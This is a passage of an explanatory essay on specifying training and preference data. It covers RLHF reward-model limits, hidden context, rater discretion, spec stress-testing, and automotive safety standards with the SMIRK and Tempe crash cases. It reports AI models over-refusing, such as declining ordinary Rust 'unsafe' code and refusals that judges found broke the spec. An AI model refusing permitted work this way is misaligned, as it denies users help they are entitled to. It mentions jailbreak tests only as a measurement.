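The penalty, with strength λ, keeps the model from losing its general command of language. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The Bradley-Terry formula has only one reward for each answer, so it assumes that all raters judge quality on the same scale. It treats their disagreements as noise, even when they want different things.

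Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A, which benefits them by one unit more than B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which benefits them by ten units more. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted rewards satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

But the average difference in benefit is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

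The reward model scores A higher, although B is better by 3.4 units on average. Collecting a million more comparisons from the same kinds of people would not change this. If the minority had preferred B by only a tenth of a unit, A would have been better by 0.56 units on average, but the recorded choices would have been the same.

Noise in raters' choices can carry a little information about how strongly they care. If raters were as inconsistent as the formula assumes, those with a slight preference for A would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would almost never pick A. A would then win 44% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would favour B by 0.25, far less than the difference of 3.4 it needs to recover.

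### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the chatbot is trained on customers' choices, it will mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

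Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the dataset, so the ranking depends on what those other answers are.

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward. If the developers had left C out, A would have come first, even though the raters' opinions of A and B would have been the same.

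Even with hidden context, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if, roughly, the hidden part of people's judgements varies in the same way for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Average benefit may not be the right goal either, because it requires comparing how strongly different people feel. It could also let a few people with extreme preferences control the result, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous. Still, a company that trains on pooled choices has adopted a voting rule, probably without discussing whether it wants that rule.

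The hidden variable can also be the question that raters answered. In about half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the rest, they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

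| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer got the higher reward | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which question each rater was answering, so it balances the two aims in a way nobody chose. The merged X-ray collections have a similar problem, but here both sets of labels may be correct.

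To detect hidden context, the team trained reward models that predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculated

r² = variance between answers / (variance between answers + average variance within an answer)

A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something that isn't in the reward model's input. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, although nothing in the training data indicated which set each comparison came from. Another version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so developers can use r² to compare datasets but not as a fixed pass mark. r² also doesn't identify the missing variable.

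The range of rewards also had a practical use. When the team used the bottom of each answer's range as its score, the better version of the method rated the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks. Agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

### What raters decide for themselves

Even raters who answer the same question have to work out what "better" means. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude *alignment discretion*, by analogy with judges' discretion in applying the law. Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. OpenAI chose the raters for one of its projects partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers.

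To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project that had asked the public how a chatbot should behave. For each principle, they used the language model GPT-4o to judge which of two answers followed it better, or whether there was no clear difference. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, either every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

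When the principles agreed on an answer, human raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but that may be too harsh, because the raters had never received these principles and some may have had good reasons that were not among the 21.

The result also depends on how GPT-4o interprets each principle. When asked to choose the better answer overall, GPT-4o went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases on HH-RLHF and 6.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the apparent arbitrariness of human raters may therefore be disagreement with GPT-4o.

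Reward models learned much of the raters' behaviour. Two reward models that the team trained on HH-RLHF went against the agreed principles in about 22% and 23% of cases. But using a reward model to train a Llama language model barely changed which answers the Llama model picked when asked to compare them. The team measured how the model judged answers it had not written, which may differ from how it writes its own.

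*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every preference label involves interpretation, because a principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify how to weigh it against other principles. If raters repeatedly put helpfulness ahead of another principle, helpfulness has priority in practice, even if the written spec does not rank its principles. A developer can discover that priority only by examining the raters' choices.

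### Reading a preference dataset

Researchers have often searched preference data for patterns they already suspected, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) introduced a method that uses language models to summarise the choices in a dataset as written principles. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a more statistical method that also doesn't require researchers to specify in advance which preferences to look for, and report that it finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

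Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then looks at pairs where a feature is strongly active and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if a language model can use it to predict, on new pairs, which answer has more of the feature.

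Finally, they estimate how each feature z relates to the raters' choices, while controlling for the difference in length ℓ:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Raters' choices can reveal preferences only about features that differ between the answers. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, for example, the choices can't reveal whether raters like formality. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose makers gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model instructed to write four answers reflecting different values, and they differed much more in content. A developer who wanted to learn about people's values could check how the answers differ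 before paying any raters.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. LMArena is a website where visitors vote for one of two models' answers. These are some of the preferences the researchers found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
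| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Developers often mix several preference datasets, which can cause problems because, as this table shows, the datasets can reward conflicting behaviour. HH-RLHF's raters favoured answers that refused dangerous requests, while LMArena's visitors voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

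Community Alignment's raters tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that people had asked about other things and the mention was irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or centre. The label was reasonable for each pair, but a reward model could learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it. Training on these labels implicitly assumes that a feature's effect in these conversations will hold in others.

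The preference against uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Raters may have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a language model could learn to sound confident even when it has no reason to be.

Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to. The features also leave a good deal unexplained, predicting choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In a check against raters' own explanations, at least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, while randomly chosen inactive features matched in 33.3%.

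The researchers then tried to correct LMArena's preference against refusals by swapping the labels on the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied, so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. Swapping 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2%, and scores in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change.

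The gain is large for a small edit, but the reward model still got most of the safety questions wrong. The researchers did not use it to train a chatbot, so the effect on actual answers is unknown. Swapping labels also replaces the visitors' judgement with the developers'. This is easy to defend when the rejected answer refused to help with a crime, but harder when reasonable people disagree about the subject.

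Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also test the assumption that all raters judge answers on the same scale. The assumption failed most clearly for formatting. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and a single reward model would favor bullet points for them too.

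### Letting people correct the inferences

A rater's choice doesn't come with a reason. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student liked the small classes, not that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model instead treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. This is a form of underspecification, since many different sets of reasons fit the same choices.

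Their method takes the common sense from a language model, which lists reasons someone might choose each option in many pairs, then condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The researchers find the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to each dimension and fit a person's preferences using only those directions. They can then show the person, in ordinary words, what the preference model has inferred and let the person correct it.

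In a test of this, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. For choices left out of the fitting, using ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Corrections had less consistent effects. Letting people confirm or remove each inference added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no detectable effect for films. Letting them adjust the strength of each inference added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The people choosing films clearly preferred the summaries that included their confirmations and removals, even though these had not made predictions more accurate. A developer who asks raters whether a description of their preferences seems right should therefore also check the description against their choices.

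The method is weakest on answers written by language models, which is where it would matter most for those models. For these answers, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the method with people on these answers.

### Stress-testing a written spec

Developers can also look for gaps by starting from the spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile goals. One user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. A model can hardly do as the user asks and also give the board sound advice.

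The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in conversations with Claude. Language models wrote a request for each pair, then rewrote it in versions where the user leaned towards one value or the other. After filtering, more than 410,000 requests remained, including a varied subset of over 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and placed each answer on the scale. If rᵢᵛ is model i's score for value v, the disagreement on request x is

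D(x) = the larger of SD(r¹) and SD(r²)

where SD is the standard deviation across models, calculated separately for the two values. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when D reached 1.5. That happens, for example, if half the models score 6 and the other half score 3. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The team also checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec, the only detailed one public at the time. Three language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the full spec and judged whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives results for 1,000 requests from each group.

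| | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus most on the last row. When five models give very different answers, at least one should satisfy a clear and consistent spec, so if all five fail, the spec may be flawed. In some cases, they found that the spec contained both safety restrictions and an instruction to assume users' best intentions, and judges could object to both helping and refusing.

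However, the increase from 1.1% to 5.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because failures of every kind are more common on requests where the models disagree. Among random requests with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% (1.1 / 23.9), compared with 6.2% (5.1 / 82.1) among requests with at least one failure and high disagreement between OpenAI's models. Most of the increase could therefore arise because these requests are harder or more sensitive.

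### What disagreement between models can mean

Of the 1,000 requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, all five models passed on 179, all five failed on 51, and the results were mixed on the other 770.

The 179 unanimous passes are probably the best evidence of a gap in the spec. In one case, a user in a dangerous area wanted to build weapons for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. The judges found that every answer complied with the spec. This is a gap only if OpenAI cares which of these answers a frightened person receives. If it does, the spec omits that preference, and which answer the person gets depends on the training data.

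In the 770 mixed cases, at least one answer satisfied most of the judges, so it was possible to comply with the spec. Many of these cases probably arose from differences in training. The five models differ in size and age, and GPT-4o was in use before OpenAI published the version of the spec that the judges applied. In an example from the wider set of twelve models, a user asked for code using "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust. Some larger models refused while smaller ones helped, perhaps because extra safety training had made the larger ones react to the word "unsafe". Such refusals can be called mistakes without changing the wording of the spec.

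Among the twelve models, those from the same developer often had similar priorities. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, while OpenAI's models expressed efficiency and Google's Gemini models expressed emotional depth. Preference data may have caused this pattern, but so may pretraining data or differences between the companies' specs.

The judges themselves are another source of uncertainty. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Any two of them agreed about 72% of the time on average, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

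κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is usually considered moderate. If any single judge's objection had counted as a failure, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the requests with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7% by majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues checked cases where the judges disagreed and concluded that most came from different readings of the spec, not from carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The judge o3 found no false statements and passed the answer, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omissions a breach of factual accuracy. Adding a sentence to the spec on whether an omission can count as inaccuracy would resolve this disagreement. But the judges' own training may have shaped how they read the spec, and o3 was also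 one of the five models under test.

How researchers ask a question can also make a preference look firm. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 language models compare values in the abstract and then choose between actions in dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, they did so at least 48.2% of the time, and some almost always did. For one large Llama model, the correlation between its abstract ranking of values and its ranking in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when it could decline to choose in the abstract comparisons. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

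This problem affects the models in Zhang and colleagues' study less, because they wrote free answers, which could land in the middle of the scale. It may matter more for preference data, because raters can seldom record a tie. A rater who sees no difference but must pick one might choose the longer answer or the one on the left, and the reward model is then trained on that habit as if it were a real preference.

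Agreement between models can mislead too, just as agreement between a coding model's programs did when they all shared the same mistake. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges considered this a failure because the spec also instructs models to present any point of view and treat no topic as off limits. A search for disagreement between models would have missed this conflict between accuracy and openness, because training had led all five to resolve it the same way.

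A developer could separate some of these explanations by rewriting the disputed sentence in the spec, then having the same judges and a few people who know what the company intended assess the same answers. If the judges now agree, the old wording was probably unclear. If they agree that some of the models' answers are wrong, the developer should next check the preference data to see which answers raters chose when the same two aims conflicted.

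## Can developers specify the data they need before collecting it?

Engineers have a practical reason to write down what a dataset must contain before they collect it, because a gap is easier to fix in a written spec than in the data. A carmaker that finds a gap in its images may have to send cars out again and pay people to label the new images. Safety standards also expect engineers to write requirements first, but machine learning is most useful for tasks whose requirements nobody can write out in full.

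*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines this conflict in ISO 26262, the main international standard on hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. Engineers who follow the standard start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and set a safety goal. They refine the goal into requirements for the system and then for its software, checking each step against the one before. The method assumes that the requirements are complete, but nobody can write complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian.

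To estimate how much this matters, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the standard's recommended methods for checking software, weighting each by how strongly it is recommended. Without a specification, engineers can use only about half of them, even if they can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, they can use 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the other verification methods, such as inspecting the code. A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has neither a full specification nor readable workings.

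Salay and Czarnecki also argue that a training set cannot serve as the specification, partly because it may include few of the rare, dangerous cases.

### Partial specifications

They propose that engineers check at the start of each project whether they can specify a safety requirement completely. If so, engineers should program it instead of using machine learning. With suitable sensors and signal processing, engineers could program "detect obstacles within 10 meters", but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters".

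A team could state everything its data must contain and still be unable to write the program itself, because describing a dataset is different from describing the function a model has to learn. It can ask for 500 images of wheelchair users without having any rule for finding a wheelchair in an array of pixels, as long as it has people who can recognise one.

Another reason developers can't fully describe the data they need is that it can vary in too many ways. Twenty yes-or-no attributes of a street scene make more than a million combinations, and nobody knows whether those twenty are the ones that matter. Any list of data requirements will therefore be incomplete, and each requirement is useful only for the failures it rules out.

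Requirements on a model's behaviour can be partial in the same way. Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification as a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy. If F is a pedestrian classifier and x an image, a necessary condition C has the form

F(x) = yes ⇒ C(x)

Their example is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. This does not define a pedestrian, but it lets a team question any label on a taller object. Another kind of constraint is an invariant, a change g to the input that should leave the output alone:

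F(g(x)) = F(x)

Here g might add snow to the picture. The invented company in the first section had a detector that missed most people away from crossings. For that company, g could move a person away from the crossing, as in the contrastive test. Its engineers could have used the same line to make extra training images.

Such constraints have assumptions of their own. An adult carrying a child on their shoulders may come close to eight feet. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest constraints based on context, such as that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. If an engineer wrote "crossing" instead of "road", the specification would contain the invented company's mistake, but a reviewer could at least read it and object. Describing a pedestrian as something with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head leaves the same problem, because a program then needs a definition of a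 leg.

Salay and Czarnecki would therefore change the standard to call for the strongest partial specification that engineers can write and a set of requirements for the data. The data should cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where an error would do more harm. A test set built this way doesn't have the same mix of cases as the road, so a model's average score on it does not estimate the model's average performance on the road. Developers have to look at the results for each group of cases.

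### Operating conditions and the Tempe crash

A dataset can cover "the range of possible inputs" only if that range has limits. Engineers set these limits with an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and light.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with very narrow operating conditions. It describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK is designed for a single-lane country road in clear weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The team chose such easy conditions so that it could finish and publish a complete safety argument.

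A system can fail within its domain without any part breaking down. ISO 26262 does not cover such failures, so the industry wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, which separates two causes. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what a component can do, such as a camera's poor vision in low sun. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions occur, even though the detector may do everything its engineers specified. Under the standard, developers look for such conditions, change the system where the risk is too high, and then test for hazardous situations that nobody has listed yet.

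A missing consideration of this kind contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it recognised too late that she was walking in front of the car.

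The board found that the system's design did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, the software assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, only when they were near a crosswalk.

The training data may have contained the same assumption, but that is a guess, because the board's investigation did not trace the data. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles across an open road could plausibly waver between classes as this one did. If it had consistently recognised a pedestrian, the software could have projected her path from her movement. More images of people crossing mid-block might have made the classification more consistent, but they would not have changed the rule about crosswalks or the decision to discard her earlier positions.

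The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The missing consideration was therefore one of several failures, and a better specification alone might not have been enough.

### From a safety requirement to a count

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, describes how to get from a hazard to a dataset. Hawkins and colleagues start with a safety requirement for the whole system and assign part of it to the learned component. At that stage the wording doesn't depend on any technology. In the first section's example, the component must identify pedestrians at a crossing "in their correct position".

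The engineers then translate it into something they can measure in a model. "In their correct position" might become a rule that the box drawn around a person is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. Other requirements concern performance, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, or robustness, such as detecting them whatever their pose. AMLAS tells engineers to write down any assumption about the operating environment that they discover while doing this.

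Data requirements come from these model requirements, and cover four properties.

| Property | What it concerns | Example from AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the examples match the setting of use | Cameras sit where they will sit on the car |
| Completeness | Whether the examples cover the range of conditions | Images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights and by street lighting |
| Accuracy | Whether the labels are right | A pedestrian's position is the edge of the body nearest the road |
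| Balance | How many examples each group has | Enough women in data for a kidney model (one real dataset was 93.6% male) |

A person in an image is many pixels wide and could have several "positions", so without a requirement like the accuracy example, labellers would have to choose one themselves. Labelling choices can matter a lot. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal photographs in which a model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers replaced the majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had agreed on through discussion.

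AMLAS also calls for a report justifying the claim that data meeting these requirements will be good enough. Justifying that claim is the hard part, because a phrase such as "all light conditions" doesn't specify how many images are needed in each.

For testing, engineers can work the number out. Suppose the invented company starts again, with these requirements.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
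| Car | Avoids hitting people anywhere on the city's roads |
| Detector | Finds at least 97% of pedestrians within 50 metres, both at crossings and away from them, in each kind of light and weather |
| Labels | Record whether each pedestrian is at a crossing |
| Test images | Show at least 530 different pedestrians away from crossings in each of six conditions: day or night, in dry weather, rain or snow |

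The 530 comes from ordinary sampling theory. If the detector finds a share p of n pedestrians, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is above 97% when

n ≥ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.97)²

For a detector that finds 98%, this gives 2.706 × 0.0196 / 0.0001, or about 530. A detector that missed nobody would need only 99 pedestrians, because 0.97⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Six conditions then require 3,180 pedestrians away from crossings. Only 2% of pedestrians in the company's original images were away from crossings, so it would have to collect images of about 159,000 pedestrians, even if those away from crossings were spread evenly over the six conditions. The counts would also show, before any training, whether the cars were saving images in snow.

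The pedestrians have to be different people in different scenes. A camera that takes ten pictures a second of one person waiting at the kerb produces hundreds of images that provide hardly more evidence than a single image would.

Recording where each pedestrian stood may be the most useful requirement in the table, and it takes the least work. The company's first test set already contained enough pedestrians away from crossings to expose the problem, but the labels didn't include their locations.

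No comparable formula exists for the number of training images a model needs. That number depends on how differently the model represents people at crossings and people away from them, and the team can usually find it only by training the model and testing it again.

### Checking SMIRK against its own requirements

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS from start to finish for SMIRK and published the result, including 20 data requirements. They took most of these from an earlier project on pedestrian crossings but replaced the word "sufficient" with explicit ranges. For example, one requirement calls for pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and another for speeds from standing still to 15 km/h.

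The team then wrote scripts to produce the images. For someone crossing the road, the scripts combined four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and two directions, which makes 560 scenarios. Another 56 scenarios had the person moving along the road. The scripts ran all 616 with each of eight simulated figures, for a total of 4,928.

The requirements and scripts are public, so outsiders can compare them. The requirement calls for some pedestrians to be standing still, but none are in the listed scenarios, where the four speeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. Borg and colleagues considered the requirement met because the boxes around people varied in shape, which suggested both walking and running.

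Another requirement is that the data include every type of pedestrian in the domain. The eight figures together meet this requirement, but the ones used for training do not. Six are adults in ordinary or business clothes, one is a boy and one is a male construction worker. The team trained the model on only two men and a woman and saved the others for tests. This was a sensible way to make the tests harder, but it meant the model learned from no children or construction workers.

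The missing child made little difference in the simulator, where SMIRK found 99.4% of children within 80 metres on the final verification images. The worker had a less obvious problem, caused by a second model in SMIRK. This "safety cage" rejects objects unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. For objects within 80 metres in the verification images, the cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

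Those extra misses were mostly images of men. Across all distances, the cage raised the number of missed images from 54 to 2,600 for men and from 74 to 87 for women. The paper lists the men as "male pedestrians", but the only man in the verification images was the construction worker. The cage was probably reacting to his appearance, which the training images lacked, though Borg and colleagues do not discuss this. All the extra misses came within 50 metres. If the worker appeared in about a third of the images at that range, as he did overall, SMIRK missed roughly 8% of his images there, above the team's limit of 7%. The rate across all pedestrians was 3.2%, and the team reported a separate check against the limit only for children. In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked for the worker all four times he appeared.

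One of the model requirements also changed between writing and testing. The written version required at least 99% of five-image sequences to contain no more than one miss, but the test allowed up to 3% of sequences to fail. With the cage on, 2.3% of the verification sequences failed, so SMIRK passed the test without meeting the written requirement.

The final simulated drives have a gap of their own. Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of the pedestrian's appearance, speed, angle, starting side and distance and the car's speed. They chose 25, using a technique meant to ensure that every pair of values occurs together at least once. But six appearances and five angles already make 30 pairs, which 25 drives cannot cover. In only one drive does the pedestrian come straight towards the car, and it is one of the two that ended in a collision. (SMIRK braked there too, but the car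 was travelling at 16 metres per second and the pedestrian, who started 20 metres away, was running towards it.)

SMIRK is still a useful example. Most developers don't publish enough for anyone to find such mismatches, and a team that had written only "sufficient variety of pedestrians" would have nothing to compare its data with. But the mismatches remained after a formal inspection of the requirements and independent testing, so someone still has to compare the data with the requirements.

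Borg and colleagues also left open what to require of negative examples, which teach a pedestrian detector what is not a pedestrian. Images of real streets include bins, signs and shadows by default, but the team's simulator contained only what they put in. The model could not tell people from simple shapes until the team added images of cylinders.

### What engineers say about specifying data

In industry, developers often have no requirement to check the data against. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked on safety-critical machine learning, most of them from five companies. Six described a lack of criteria for how varied or complete the data should be. One interviewee's team had agreed to collect images in "varying weather conditions", and the interviewee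 asked the interviewers what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain or snow.

Three of the ten traced the problem to uncertainty about the design domain. In some cases, teams also let the available data determine the domain instead of using the domain to decide what data to collect. If a team defines its domain by looking at its images, checking the images against that domain won't reveal any gaps.

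Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave little help. ISO 26262 has guidance on how often hardware may fail, but nothing similar for software that is right only some of the time, and one interviewee complained that it did not cover whether data are representative. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is meant to fill this gap for road vehicles. It treats datasets as something to specify and analyse for safety in their own right, but each company must still decide which conditions matter and how many examples are enough.

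A team that has collected the right images still has to tell people how to label them. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) is based on 19 interviews about labelling with people from six companies and four research organisations in automated driving. In 16 of the interviews, people mentioned gaps in how edge cases (rare or ambiguous situations) were handled. For example, it was unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, and labellers could interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object in different ways.

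Longer instructions don't necessarily help. One interviewee considered it contradictory to want concise guidelines that cover every detail, and another found that each attempt to define edge cases uncovered more exceptions. Teams therefore tended to revise their rules during labelling. Unless they relabel the earlier images, the dataset contains two definitions of a pedestrian, and a model learns some mixture of them. Several interviewees recommended recording which version of the rules applied to each batch, and one had been unable to trace a fault because nobody had kept that record.

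Budgets and deadlines also introduced assumptions. Some teams could label only 20% of the data they collected, so whoever picked that 20% also decided what the model would learn from. Labellers sometimes skipped hard cases to meet quotas. A count of finished labels would not reveal this, because it excludes any person they left unlabelled.

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) offers a format for writing such rules. It includes a card that helps the people involved negotiate what they need from the labels, and a template for stating the labelling requirements for each scenario. An entry for roadworks, for example, might specify whether a worker standing behind a barrier is a pedestrian and whether the box around him should include his shovel. The format could prevent labellers from labelling the same scenario differently, but only if someone has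 thought of that scenario.

Causal models are meant to help with an earlier step, deciding which attributes to put into the requirements. Heyn, Mao and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is quoted in the first section, propose that engineers draw a diagram of what influences what and derive their data requirements from it. In the invented company's diagram, "near a crossing" would have one arrow to "image saved", because the cars saved images when they slowed for crossings, and another to "appearance", because people there have white stripes under their feet and often face across the road. Together, the arrows would show that the company's method of collecting images affected how pedestrians looked in them.

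The company could then save images at random times, or collect images of people away from crossings. A diagram like this gives a reason for choosing one attribute out of the thousands in a street scene. It also makes omissions easier to discuss, since a missing arrow is a claim that one thing does not affect another. But an engineer who never thought about crossings would have left them out of the diagram.

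### Do written requirements prevent failures?

Most of the evidence for these methods is what practitioners believe about them. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that fixing labelling errors caused by a tight budget had cost three times as much as labelling properly the first time. That may well be right, but it is one person's account, and the study didn't compare projects that had good requirements with projects that had bad ones. The figure of 16 interviews out of 19 shows how many people raised a problem, not how many faulty models the problem produced.

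SMIRK's safety argument doesn't compare the system with one built without data requirements either. The brake worked in nearly all of its simulated drives, but Borg and colleagues may not have needed the requirements to make it detect a single pedestrian on an empty road in sunshine.

There is better evidence that particular changes to data help. When the specialists discussed their labels, they reduced a model's errors by 30%, and a labelling requirement could make such discussion compulsory. In Langosco and colleagues' video game, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. A one-line data requirement would have achieved the same. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem, whereas an engineer writing requirements has to guess which of many attributes will matter.

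So it is reasonable to expect a requirement to prevent the failure it describes, as long as someone checks the data against it. These studies don't show whether teams that write requirements anticipate enough failures to make their systems safer. Crash data can't settle that soon, because crashes are too rare and have too many causes.

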